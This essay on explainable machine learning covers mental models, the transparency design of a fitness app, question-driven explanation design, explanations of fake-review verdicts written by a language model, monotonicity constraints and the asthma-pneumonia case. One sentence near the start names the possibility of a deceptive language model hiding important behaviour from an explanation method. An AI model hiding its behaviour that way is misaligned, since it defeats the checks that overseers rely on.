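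They also concede that language models have little insight into why they perform well or badly, so a fluent explanation may be wrong. The method relies on a cooperative language model and could miss important behavior in a deceptive one, so they consider methods that examine the internal workings better suited to high-stakes safety checks. The user model can also affect a language model's answers in subtle and unwanted ways. The paper argues for a research direction and contains no experiment, so it offers no evidence that people would form better mental models.

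An interviewer's colleagues can dispute the transcript, but a conversation with a language model may leave a team with nothing it can easily compare. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, so that people can check what they have understood. If the summary also listed the beliefs the system had attributed to the representative, he could correct them.

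## How do teams decide what people need in order to have confidence?

The survey of the bank's 80 representatives found more beliefs than would fit in a guide or on a screen, so the data scientist has to choose which ones to address and judge whether addressing them will give the representatives any confidence in the system. The design manager in Hong and colleagues' study wanted to ask people what they need "in order to have confidence". But people can't ask about something they don't know exists, and some who ask for a reason really want somebody to change the result.

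### An app with imaginary coaches

In 2017 the fitness app Freeletics Bodyweight Coach gave users a new training plan every week. A program calculated each plan from details such as the user's height, weight, goals and fitness level, but the app did not explain how. Some users thought human coaches wrote the plans, and asked customer service to have the coaches adapt the workouts to their preferences. Others received short workouts meant to help them recover, and did two or three days' worth in one session, which can lead to overtraining and injury.

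*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider et al., 2018) describes how a team of eight spent six months trying to correct such beliefs. Four were university researchers, and two designers, a product manager and a sports scientist came from the company. They developed a five-stage process.

The team began with an expert mental model, a simplified description of the main things the program takes into account. It doesn't record what any one expert believes, and a company can leave out its trade secrets. The AI developers presented the program at a workshop, the team wrote the description, and the developers corrected it. Two components had the strongest influence on a training plan. The first is the athlete's performance class. The program assigns each athlete to one of nine classes by comparing their workout times with those of similar athletes, and a higher class means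 harder workouts. The second is a twelve-week training cycle that alternates hard training with recovery.

The researchers established the user mental model through interviews, which included a drawing task, with 14 active users they found in a city park popular for workouts. Most suspected that age, gender and past workout times mattered, all of which the app already showed. None knew that the program used six months of workout times to set a performance class, so they could not know that one slow workout would not immediately change their plan. None knew about the training cycle either, and some took the easy workouts as a sign of a poor plan and trained more than it prescribed.

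The next stage produced the target mental model, meaning what users should understand once the app explains itself. It combines what users already have right with the gaps and errors that somebody considers worth fixing:

target mental model = what users already have right + missing or mistaken components that users want explained or that the team thinks would help them

To find out what users wanted, the team wrote 19 cards about components of the program. Some stated only that a component affects the choice of workouts, while others explained how. Eleven people, including current users, former users and people who had never used the app, sorted the cards by how interesting and helpful they were, and could set aside any that seemed irrelevant. The four highest-ranked cards covered performance class, workout times, the training cycle, and whether the training focused on strength or cardio.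 All four were the detailed versions, so these people did not want the explanations to be as simple as possible.

The cards let people judge things they had never heard of. Nobody in the park could have asked for an explanation of the training cycle, but people could recognise it as interesting once they saw it on a card. However, sorting measures interest more directly than need. Users needed to know about the training cycle more than any other component for their own safety, and it happened to be popular too. If it had ranked last, the team could still have included it, because the definition lets the team add components on its own judgment.

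During prototyping, team members and other employees sketched ideas, voted on them and turned two of the most promising into clickable prototypes. Each prototype showed a short explanation within the app's normal sequence of screens and offered more detail on another screen.

For the evaluation, seven active users tried one prototype and nine tried the other, though the paper's counts of women and men add up to 15 rather than 16. They thought aloud as they explored, then answered questions such as what influence better or worse workout times have. The researchers compared the replies with model answers. Fifteen people gave right or nearly right answers about the training cycle, 14 about performance classes, and all of them about workout times. Fourteen found the explanations interesting and informative. Several overlooked the buttons that led to the details.

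Since nobody in the park had known about the training cycle, the explanations probably taught people something. But the 16 people who read them were not the people from the park, and they answered soon after reading. Eiband and colleagues did not measure trust or check whether users stopped cramming three days' training into one. They also report no result on whether users still believed in human coaches.

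The users who contacted the coaches wanted different workouts. They can learn from an explanation that no coach exists, but they still have no one to ask for different workouts. Eiband and colleagues consider communication from the user to the system important, but they left it out of the project.

According to Chazette and colleagues, Tsai and Brusilovsky applied the same process to a social recommender system. They surveyed 14 people about their mental models and set the target through a study with 15 participants. They then designed 25 interfaces to explain five ways of making recommendations, and evaluated them to select the best.

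### Starting from users' questions

A team can also start with the questions users ask. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled typical questions about AI systems into the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. They started with questions that existing explanation methods can answer, then added others that 20 designers at IBM had heard from users or expected them to ask. The bank has nine categories, shown here with examples for the caterer's loan.

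| Category | What the representative might ask | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the system judge applications in general? | The features that matter most overall |
| Why | Why did she score 22 per cent? | A feature attribution, or similar past borrowers |
| Why not | Why didn't she pass, when the bakery next door did? | The differences that separate the two |
| What if | What would she score if she asked for $15,000? | The new score |
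| How to be that | What would have to change for her to pass? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change without reversing the refusal? | The range of values that leads to the same result |
| Data | Did the old loans include caterers? | A description of the training data |
| Performance | For which borrowers is the score less reliable? | Error rates or known weaknesses |
| Output | What should I do with a score of 22 per cent? | Advice on how to use the score |

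The designers' interviews contained 170 user questions, and the original categories covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products in general and sorted the other 24 into new types, such as questions about how the system would change over time or what other people had experienced with it.

The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top. One who worked on a supply-chain tool said the reason for a late delivery determines what the user does next. If the cause is the weather, nothing will help, but a small problem may need only a quick phone call. Designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, because lay users find accuracy figures hard to interpret and the system may do worse on real cases than on test data. They still thought users should know the system's limits and whether it is good enough for a particular purpose.

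These are designers' accounts of what users ask, so they could contain the misjudgments that the question bank is meant to prevent. *Questioning the AI* acknowledges this limit. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) used the bank in a study of people working with an AI system and found recurring needs that the bank didn't cover.

### Fifty-four questions from clinicians

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a four-step design process in which teams collect users' questions, sort and prioritize them, match them to explanation methods, and then design and test the result. They tried it on a hospital project with an ML model that predicted patients' risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay.

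The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses. They discussed the clinicians' work and how AI might help with it, then asked what the clinicians would want to understand about such a system. They also asked why each question mattered and what a good answer would look like. They collected 54 questions, 3 to 12 from each person. The person who asked 12 had a lot of experience with AI, which suggests that people with less experience had needs they could not put into questions.

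All nine clinicians asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how to reduce the risk. Five asked about the training data, which surprised the researchers, who had not mentioned data when describing the system. Four asked about performance, but none used a standard measure such as accuracy. They wanted to know, for instance, which patients the system might work worse for.

People could ask the same question for different purposes. A clinician might ask "why" to learn something new about the patient, choose a treatment, decide whether the case deserved more time, or judge whether this prediction was reliable. Liao and colleagues therefore analysed the purposes separately and used them to judge the design.

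This led the team to correct its first design. To show how to reduce a patient's risk, that design listed the features that would lower the predicted risk if they changed, including past emergency visits and mood disorders. A clinician can't undo an emergency visit, and one clinician had already complained in an interview, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers excluded features that nobody can change. With help from healthcare experts, the team linked many of the remaining features to actions a clinician could take, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or referring a smoker to a support programme.

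The links came from medical knowledge, which the method that produced the list did not include. The method shows only which changes would lower the score, and a lower score does not guarantee a healthier patient.

Convenience also influenced some of the answers. To explain individual predictions, the team chose a method for which it already had code, rather than LIME or SHAP. Clinicians had asked where the system was weak. The engineers doubted that general descriptions of its weaknesses would be useful, so the design showed a confidence level for each prediction instead. Designers interviewed for the question bank had repeatedly dismissed such scores because users could not tell what to do with them. A "low confidence" label warns a clinician about one patient but doesn't show which kinds of patient the system handles badly.

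Liao and colleagues kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so the published case shows how the process changed a design but not whether clinicians worked better with it.

Starting from questions would suit the bank's representative, because he knows he wants to ask what the caterer can do differently. It would have worked less well for the fitness app, because a user who thinks a human coach writes the plans has no reason to ask how a program chooses recovery weeks. The team could use both approaches, first collecting questions and then showing users cards about the parts of the system nobody asked about.

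A language model could also work out what type of explanation each question calls for. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, then runs a suitable explanation tool and writes up the result. Chari and colleagues tested it in 2024 on a diabetes dataset. More than 90 per cent of the 20 university students and researchers who rated it responded positively when asked whether it helped them trust the AI. But the written explanations scored only 25 per cent for faithfulness to the material they were based on. People can evidently gain confidence from explanations that depart from the evidence, so a team should not rely on reported trust alone.

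### Explaining fake reviews in shoppers' own terms

The fitness team studied what users believed about the program. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, instead start from users' mental models of the problem. Their method, MIND-X, has six steps:

1. Choose or build the ML model.
2. Find out how users judge the subject themselves.
3. Have a program, such as a language model, explain each decision in terms that match those judgments.
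4. Decide what the explanation should achieve, such as trust or easier understanding.
5. Adapt the explanation to that goal, the audience and the situation.
6. Test it with people.

They applied it to fake product reviews. In August 2025 they interviewed ten people, who thought aloud as they judged genuine and fake reviews. All ten had university degrees, and seven worked or studied in computing or human-computer interaction.

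The interviewees tended to trust short reviews in plain words, reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and casual photos. They distrusted long and detailed reviews, repeated recommendations, studio-quality pictures and stories that contradicted themselves. One person took repeated words as a sign of real excitement, but found too much optimism suspicious. Interviewees also realised that their rules of thumb could mislead them. One had thought that fake reviews were long and polished until the system's classifications showed otherwise.

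The researchers wrote these rules of thumb into instructions for ChatGPT, which served as both the ML model and the explainer. ChatGPT had to classify a review as real or fake, then name at least two or three cues, how people would perceive each one, and why it affected the classification. If cues conflicted, it had to explain which one outweighed the other. In a second set of instructions, the researchers asked it to turn this output into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language for a shopper who needed to understand the decision quickly. For this step, they gave it only its earlier output, not the review.

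One explanation gave several reasons why a review was fake, including generic praise, awkward grammar and a supposed contradiction. The reviewer had bought the product for a daughter's Christmas present and for a son's birthday, but a parent could have bought it twice.

To test the explanations, the researchers recruited 192 people online and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. The other 166 each looked at six reviews, each shown with a written explanation from ChatGPT and a version of the text with words highlighted in color. The highlighting came from a different ML model and marked the words that contributed most to that model's prediction. People compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

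| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants preferred the written explanations on every measure. Naveed and colleagues treated the 996 ratings as independent, although each person gave six, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The conclusion holds anyway, because even the smallest preference would be more than eight standard errors from zero if each person counted only once.

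In their comments, many people called the highlighting arbitrary or confusing, since it showed which words mattered but not why. A few liked it for its speed. Some found the written explanations too long, and several suggested combining them with highlighting.

### What the comparison leaves open

The six results are closer to two independent results. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and both overlapped heavily with ratings of trust, help with the decision and persuasiveness. Only mental effort was fairly separate. People seem to have formed one overall impression of each explanation and based the other five ratings on it.

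The comparison can't show that the interviews made the explanations better, because no group saw explanations that ChatGPT had written without the interviewees' rules of thumb. Any fluent paragraph might have done better than colored words. Naveed and colleagues argue, plausibly, that fluent language alone doesn't make an explanation relevant, but they didn't test this. A fair test would give two groups explanations of the same decisions from the same language model, and include the rules of thumb for only one group.

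It also doesn't show that the explanations were true. The instructions asked for reasoning like the interviewees' own, not for an account of how ChatGPT had reached its classification. The two explanations also came from different ML models, so people were not comparing two accounts of the same decision process.

ChatGPT had classified all the reviews in the test correctly. A persuasive explanation does no harm when the classification is right, but the study didn't test whether shoppers would notice a wrong classification. It also didn't measure whether people became better at spotting fake reviews, only what they thought of the explanations.

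At the bank, MIND-X could produce an explanation that fits the representative's mental model of the problem but gives him a false one of the system. Suppose the data scientist collects the representative's beliefs and has a language model use them to explain why the caterer was refused. The representative believes that clean payment records and savings matter, so the explanation might be that her savings are too small to get her through a bad month. He would find this convincing, but her savings lowered her score by only 3 points, and the refusal was mostly due to her uneven income.

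Naveed and colleagues describe a choice between explanations that are faithful to the ML model but make no sense to users, and explanations that make sense but may not match what the ML model did. They propose testing both whether an explanation lets people understand and check how the ML model decided, and whether it connects the decision to evidence people can assess for themselves. Their own study did not directly test either.

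### When the reasons are not enough

All these teams assumed they should explain the system, and then asked which parts to explain. Clinicians often want something other than an explanation, or want an explanation only because it helps them get that other thing.

In Liao and colleagues' question bank interviews, a designer of a clinical tool thought it shouldn't start by explaining its treatment recommendations. The designer said that doctors know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that choice. The tool searched medical literature, so the designer had it show the papers that matched the patient and their evidence for or against a treatment, as a doctor would do for a colleague. With this design, the designer said, "the black box kind of disappears". Doctors could check the evidence without knowing how the tool had found it. Another designer said that doctors cared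 most about not having their workflow interrupted, so every extra explanation had a drawback.

The clinicians in the hospital project wanted reasons for the system's predictions, but about half also wanted to know whose records it had learned from. The clinician with the most questions told Liao and colleagues that she needed some background on the method because she would be responsible for the outcome. When a prediction didn't fit her clinical experience, she wanted the explanation to help her decide whether to rely on that experience instead.

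Research from 2019 had suggested the same. Chari and colleagues cite a study of clinicians by Tonekaboni and colleagues among those which found that explanation tools often leave out the medical context experts need before they can act. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) described Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that Duke Health first used in its adult emergency department. Duke Health paid to develop, validate and integrate the system. There was also a clinical study, and the research institute Data & Society did a qualitative evaluation, paid for by other funders. Such studies can show whether a system performs well and how staff use it, even if nobody can explain its individual predictions.

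An explanation can be useful without describing the ML model. In more recent fieldwork by Sporsem and colleagues, Norwegian clinicians found a graph of risk over time useful. But those clinicians were already experts at reading videos of infants. A branch representative who sees the caterer's bank statements may not know what to look for.

Clinicians may still need reasons, since "why" was the only question that all nine clinicians in the hospital project asked. But they asked it for different purposes, and some of those purposes call for other kinds of evidence.

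### What different evidence can give confidence about

Suppose the representative asks whether he can rely on the caterer's score of 22 per cent. The data scientist could show him the ML model's track record. A single refusal can't prove the score right or wrong, because even if the score is perfectly accurate, 78 out of 100 such borrowers would repay. She has to look at a group. Among old borrowers whose records she kept out of the training data, she finds 400 with scores of about 22 per cent, and 88 of them defaulted:

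88 / 400 = 22 per cent

The scores are therefore about right for this group of borrowers. But only ten of the 400 were caterers, so the track record provides almost no evidence about caterers. One of the ten defaulted, which means the true default rate for caterers with this score could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Other kinds of evidence have different gaps.

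| Evidence | Example at the bank | What it can give confidence about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Uneven income raised the caterer's score most. | What drove this score, if the explanation is accurate | Whether uneven income is a good reason to refuse a caterer |
| Track record | Of 400 borrowers with similar scores, 88 defaulted. | How well the scores match results in the group tested | Whether they are right for a small or new group |
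| Guarantee | Asking for more money never lowers the score. | That the ML model follows this rule in every case | Whether the rule is right and the score accurate |
| Limits | The training data contained few caterers. | When to be careful with a score | What to decide instead |
| A person to ask | The credit analyst can review a refusal. | That somebody can consider facts the ML model lacks | Whether that person judges better than the ML model |

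A shape constraint can provide a guarantee of this kind. Only one item in the table, a person to ask, can change the result, which is what the fitness users wanted from their imaginary coaches. Providing such a person is expensive, and it helps little if the analyst has no authority to overrule the system or no time to look at the case.

Which of these the representative needs depends on his task. To answer the caterer, he needs to know the reason and that a request for $12,000 would have passed. To decide whether to argue her case, he needs to know that the ML model has seen few caterers and that the analyst will take his call. He doesn't need the overall track record for this conversation, but the bank's managers need it to decide whether to use the system.

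## When an ML model and a person disagree, who decides which is wrong?

The bank could let the credit analyst review the decision to refuse the caterer, but this helps only if somebody can tell whether the analyst or the ML model is right about her. A surprising score has several possible causes, and sometimes neither the analyst nor the model is wrong.

### Four causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Example at the bank | What would reveal it |
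|---|---|---|
| The person has a false belief | The representative thinks family firms don't default. | Default rates for family firms in the old loans |
| The ML model is wrong | It gives firms over 80 years old a score near zero, because the only three in the old loans repaid. | More loans to such firms |
| The data contain an artefact | Clerks typed 0 when an applicant left the savings box blank, so people with no savings look fairly safe. | Somebody who knows how the clerks filled in the form |
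| The two answer different questions | The analyst judges whether the bank will get its money back. The ML model predicts three missed payments. | A comparison of the two definitions |

An artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected or recorded the data, and not from the subject itself.

All four causes produce a score that somebody did not expect, so they look alike on the screen, but each needs a different response. The bank should teach the representative about family firms, find more data on old ones, correct the savings records, and have the analyst and the data scientist agree on what counts as a bad loan. One case can also have several causes. The ML model was trained on few caterers, so its score for this one may be wrong, and the analyst would object to its definition of default even if the score were right.

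According to Hong and colleagues, a mismatch without an explanation can lead to frustration and growing mistrust of the system. An explanation can narrow down the cause, but "uneven monthly income" would fit at least three of the four causes.

### Why the developer often becomes the judge

The developers in those interviews tended to settle disagreements by their own view of the right answer, probably in part for practical reasons. At the bank, only the data scientist can open the old records, retrain the ML model and see whether a pattern persists. The analyst can only object, and she treats his objection as a report of a possible fault, which she accepts or rejects.

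She is also a party to the dispute, since she chose the features and the definition of default. She can point to a held-out test, which measures the ML model's error on old loans kept out of the training data. The test catches overfitting, where an ML model has learned chance patterns in the training records that don't recur. But it can't catch an artefact or a badly chosen definition of default, because the held-out loans share both.

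The analyst is in a better position if he can state his belief precisely enough for the developer to build it into the ML model. They can then compare that version with one that doesn't respect his belief.

### Writing a belief into an ML model

A shape constraint does this for beliefs about how the score may change with a feature. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees used such constraints to guarantee that an ML model met end-users' expectations. The usual example is monotonicity: if two cases differ only in that feature *j* is higher in the second, the second must not score lower. If *f* is the score and all other features stay the same, then for every increase δ > 0:

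*f*(*x*ⱼ + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*ⱼ)

For a feature that should never raise the score, the sign is reversed.

In a linear model, the score is a constant plus each feature times its weight. Raising feature *j* by δ changes the score by *w*ⱼ × δ, so the rule holds exactly when the weight *w*ⱼ is zero or more. The training program can enforce this by resetting the weight to zero whenever a training step makes it negative. The same condition works for logistic regression, because converting the score into a probability keeps cases in the same order.

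A straight line can't describe a risk that climbs and then levels off. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, therefore used a generalized additive model in which the curve for each feature consists of straight pieces that join 20 points. The positions of the points are fixed in advance, and training sets their heights, β₁ to β₂₀. The curve never falls if

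β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ … ≤ β₂₀

After each training step, the program moves the heights to the nearest set of values in the right order. For example, neighbouring heights of 5 and 3 both become 4. No other curve involves this feature, so keeping this curve in order guarantees the rule for the whole ML model. The rule then holds for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the data.

### Better grades, lower scores

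Wang and Gupta tried this on records of 27,234 law students. The ML models used two features, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) score, to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam. Without constraints, a neural network sometimes penalised better results. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a GPA of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had the same problem, and the additive model had it with GPA.

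| ML model | Constraints | Accuracy on held-out students |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | None | 94.89% |
| Additive model | GPA and LSAT | 94.97% |
| Neural network | None | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | None | 94.80% |

The constrained additive model correctly predicted the outcomes of about four more of the roughly 5,400 held-out students than the unconstrained one, a difference too small to show which model is more accurate. Someone who believes that better grades never hurt a student's chances can build that belief into the model without losing accuracy, but this result doesn't prove that the belief is true.

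The odd dips may be overfitting, since few students had some of the combinations of grades and scores. Wang and Gupta also describe how clean data could produce a dip. Suppose a large university gave every student a GPA of 2.7. If its students were strong, a 2.7 would be a good sign, and an ML model without a feature for the university would predict more accurately by rewarding it. Wang and Gupta would presumably still want the constraint, because they consider it unfair to penalise somebody for better grades. Used this way, a shape constraint is a policy about how to treat people, and it can be a good policy even if it makes predictions slightly worse.

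Their credit experiment, which used records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan, is closer to the caterer's case. An unconstrained additive model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind on their bills than among people two or three months behind, because so few people were far behind that their average was noisy. When the model used two features, a constraint against this barely changed accuracy (81.55 per cent without it, 81.60 with it). With 24 features and six constraints, accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to chance, since accuracy on the training data had hardly moved. But it amounts to about 70 more wrong predictions among the 6,000 held-out borrowers, and repeating the experiment with other random splits would show whether they are right.

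### Testing the analyst's belief

Suppose an early version of the bank's ML model had no constraints, and the analyst noticed that the risk score dropped once an applicant asked for more than $30,000. He believes asking for more money never makes a borrower safer. The data scientist trains a second version that enforces this rule and compares both on 10,000 held-out loans. The numbers are invented, and both versions use the amount requested as their only feature to keep the arithmetic short.

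| Sum requested | Held-out loans | Defaults | Predicted without the rule | Predicted with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $20,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 6% | 6% |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | 3,000 | 360 | 12% | 10% |
| Over $30,000 | 2,000 | 140 | 7% | 10% |

The training loans had the same default rates as the held-out loans, so the version without the rule predicts each group's rate correctly. The version with the rule can't predict a drop from 12 to 7 per cent, so the best it can do is give both upper groups their combined rate of (360 + 140) / 5,000, or 10 per cent.

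To measure the error, the data scientist counts a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, subtracts the predicted probability, squares the result and averages over all the loans. In a group with default rate *r* and prediction *p*, the average is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*². Weighted by the size of the groups, this gives:

without the rule: 0.5 × 0.0564 + 0.3 × 0.1056 + 0.2 × 0.0651 = 0.0729

with the rule: 0.5 × 0.0564 + 0.3 × 0.1060 + 0.2 × 0.0660 = 0.0732

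The overall difference is tiny, but the version with the rule predicted 200 defaults among the largest loans, and there were only 140. That gap is too big to be chance, so the data scientist concludes that the analyst is wrong.

She may be mistaken, because at least two histories could explain the table. In one, a senior lender interviewed everyone who asked for more than $30,000 and phoned the borrowers every month. The large loans did well because he looked after them. If the bank now replaces him with the score, large loans will lose this protection, and the version without the rule will underestimate their risk.

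In the other history, bigger firms ask for bigger loans and fail less often. The ML model has no feature for firm size, so the sum requested stands in for it, and the version without the rule will continue to predict better. The analyst is still right in one sense, because a particular firm doesn't become safer by asking for more, so the representative would be giving bad advice if he told the caterer to request $35,000.

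The data scientist cannot tell the two histories apart with any calculation on these 10,000 loans and this one feature, so she has to ask how the bank handled large loans. She can also add firm size as a feature and repeat the comparison. If size explains the pattern, the two versions should have nearly the same error.

Many beliefs don't fit this kind of rule. The analyst's main complaint is that the ML model ignores the catering season, and a constraint can't refer to a feature that doesn't exist. Wang and Gupta also point out that monotonicity doesn't apply directly to inputs without an order, such as addresses or photos, and that an unconstrained feature can carry the same unwanted effect as a constrained one.

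### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case similar to the senior lender's. In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate ML models tried, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that an ML model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

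Another candidate produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule contradicts medical sense, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals relying on an ML model that classed such patients as low-risk might have sent them home without the treatment that lowered their risk.

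A held-out test would not have exposed the danger, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Recognizing it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients. The abstract of a talk on the case, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, acknowledges that asthma patients have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A model trained on the records therefore predicts a patient's risk of death with the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without it. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who need to know the risk with the usual care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

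The team rejected the neural networks, though it could have fixed the asthma problem by, for example, retraining them without asthma patients. The team was worried because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care and so looked safe. The team used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

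Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with some extra terms for pairs of features, on 14,199 patients from the project. It was more accurate than logistic regression on the same data (an AUC of 0.858 against 0.843), and people could still inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more intensive care, but want further investigation before anybody edits the terms.

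Other strange curves had different causes. The records gave 91 per cent of patients a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured the rate or had assumed it was normal. Nobody in the data had a rate between 40 and 120. The risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump. The second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but it could also be an accident of training. The risk fell after age 100, probably because the model overfitted to the very few patients that old. In Caruana's slides, a monotonicity constraint fixes this.

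### Who may edit the curve?

An expert can repair an additive model by hand. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting the asthma term does not bias the predictions as a whole. The expert can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but deleting it is easier to defend. Redrawing requires a number for the added risk, which the expert can't estimate from the records if nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care. Withholding that care to find out would be unethical. The case is strong evidence that domain knowledge can find a dangerous fault, but Caruana and colleagues did not test an edited ML model on patients, so it doesn't show how well the repair would have worked.

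*GAM Changer* is a visual tool for making such edits. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents it as a way for domain experts and data scientists to bring an ML model into line with their knowledge and values, and describes two examples of editing and a user study. An earlier paper, *GAM Changer* (2021), explains the safeguards. Users get continuous feedback on an edit's effects, others can see the edits, and anyone can reverse them. The 2021 paper leaves open when to edit an ML model and how to audit the edits.

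These questions matter because whoever holds the tool decides whether the ML model or the person is wrong. The bank's analyst could flatten the curve for uneven income, and the caterer would probably pass, but so would every shopkeeper whose uneven income really is a warning, because the model doesn't distinguish between the trades. The analyst's belief about caterers would be true, but the edit would make other people's scores less accurate. The analyst would do better to ask the data scientist for a new feature.

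### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

An expert who removes every surprising pattern from a model will also remove the ones that are real discoveries. A chief technology officer in Hong and colleagues' study worried about ML models that predict better than people without any explanation of how, because the people who work with them then have no way to improve their own predictions.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2025, tested whether people can learn from a superior ML model. They used AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself. They call what people know *H* and what the machine knows *M*. In their view, most interpretability research stays within the overlap of the two, while they looked for *M* − *H*, the knowledge that only the machine has. Their method has four steps:

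1. They look for concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They represent each concept as a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity inside the network, and use the list with the smallest total size that still meets the conditions defining the concept. They are most interested in concepts that lead to a plan, which takes a series of moves to carry out.
2. They keep a concept only if it is teachable, meaning that another AI program without the concept can learn it and use it in a task.
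3. They keep it only if it is new, meaning that it contains information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
4. They turn the remaining concepts into puzzles, each with a chess position and AlphaZero's solution.

In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the queen's side.

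Schut and colleagues compared how well four of the world's top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves in the puzzles before and after studying examples of its play. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rule out some ideas too early because they have learned which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits.

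The study tested only four players, and practice with this kind of puzzle could explain some of their improvement. It measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show that the players would win more games. The players also had to work out the ideas from examples, without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly for their skill at this, so weaker players might learn much less. The method searches only for concepts that the network stores in a simple form, so it can miss others.

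Treating AlphaZero as the teacher is reasonable because the results of chess games provide a test that is independent of both the model and the human expert. If a plan keeps winning, it is good, no matter how odd it looks to a grandmaster. The pneumonia records provided no such test for the question that mattered, because they couldn't show what would have happened to the asthma patients at home. A bank has the same problem with people it refuses a loan, since it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

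### Developers who wanted the experts out

Without an independent judge, the outcome depends on how an organisation divides the work. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports on a two-year observation of developers building an ML system to help a large international organisation hire people. The developers intended to get the hiring experts "out the loop". People who introduce machine learning often claim that it finds the truth in data and so produces better insights than experts do, which implies that an expert who disagrees with the ML model is wrong.

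The developers could not keep this up. They wanted knowledge that did not depend on the experts, but the system also had to be relevant to hiring, so they went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that machine learning and domain expertise depend on each other. In this organisation, the developers still decided when to include the experts' knowledge, which fits the idea of the developer as judge.

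### Police staff who replaced the predictions

The Dutch police, by contrast, had a group of staff between the developers and the end-users. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of fieldwork there. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives a full account based on 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews.

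The police's own data scientists had built a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It was a logistic regression with 47 variables, such as the average house price in an area and the time since the last burglary. It showed its predictions as colored squares on a map. The police managers who assigned patrols never really looked at the map. They left that to intelligence officers, office staff with low status who had previously searched databases for the police.

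At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a long list, which the managers found useless. The data scientists wanted them to add the likely causes, but the officers didn't know why a square had turned red. They asked the data scientists, who gave them the list of variables but didn't say which ones mattered for a particular square. One officer said even the top three variables would have helped.

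The data scientists claimed that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. This is hard to accept for a logistic regression, because they could have multiplied each variable by its weight and listed the three largest results for every square. The officers would have had to read the list carefully, since some of the variables overlap, but it would have given them something to check. Waardenburg attributes the model's opacity in practice to the amount of data, the number of predictions and the automatic weekly updates.

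The officers then searched the police reports for reasons and found a probable artefact. When a burglary happens while the residents are out, the report gives a span of time, such as 8:00 to 18:00. The system apparently counted only the start of the span, which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. When the officers suggested another way to calculate the times, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". An officer also reported that the system was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed. A data scientist answered that "it really was a parking area".

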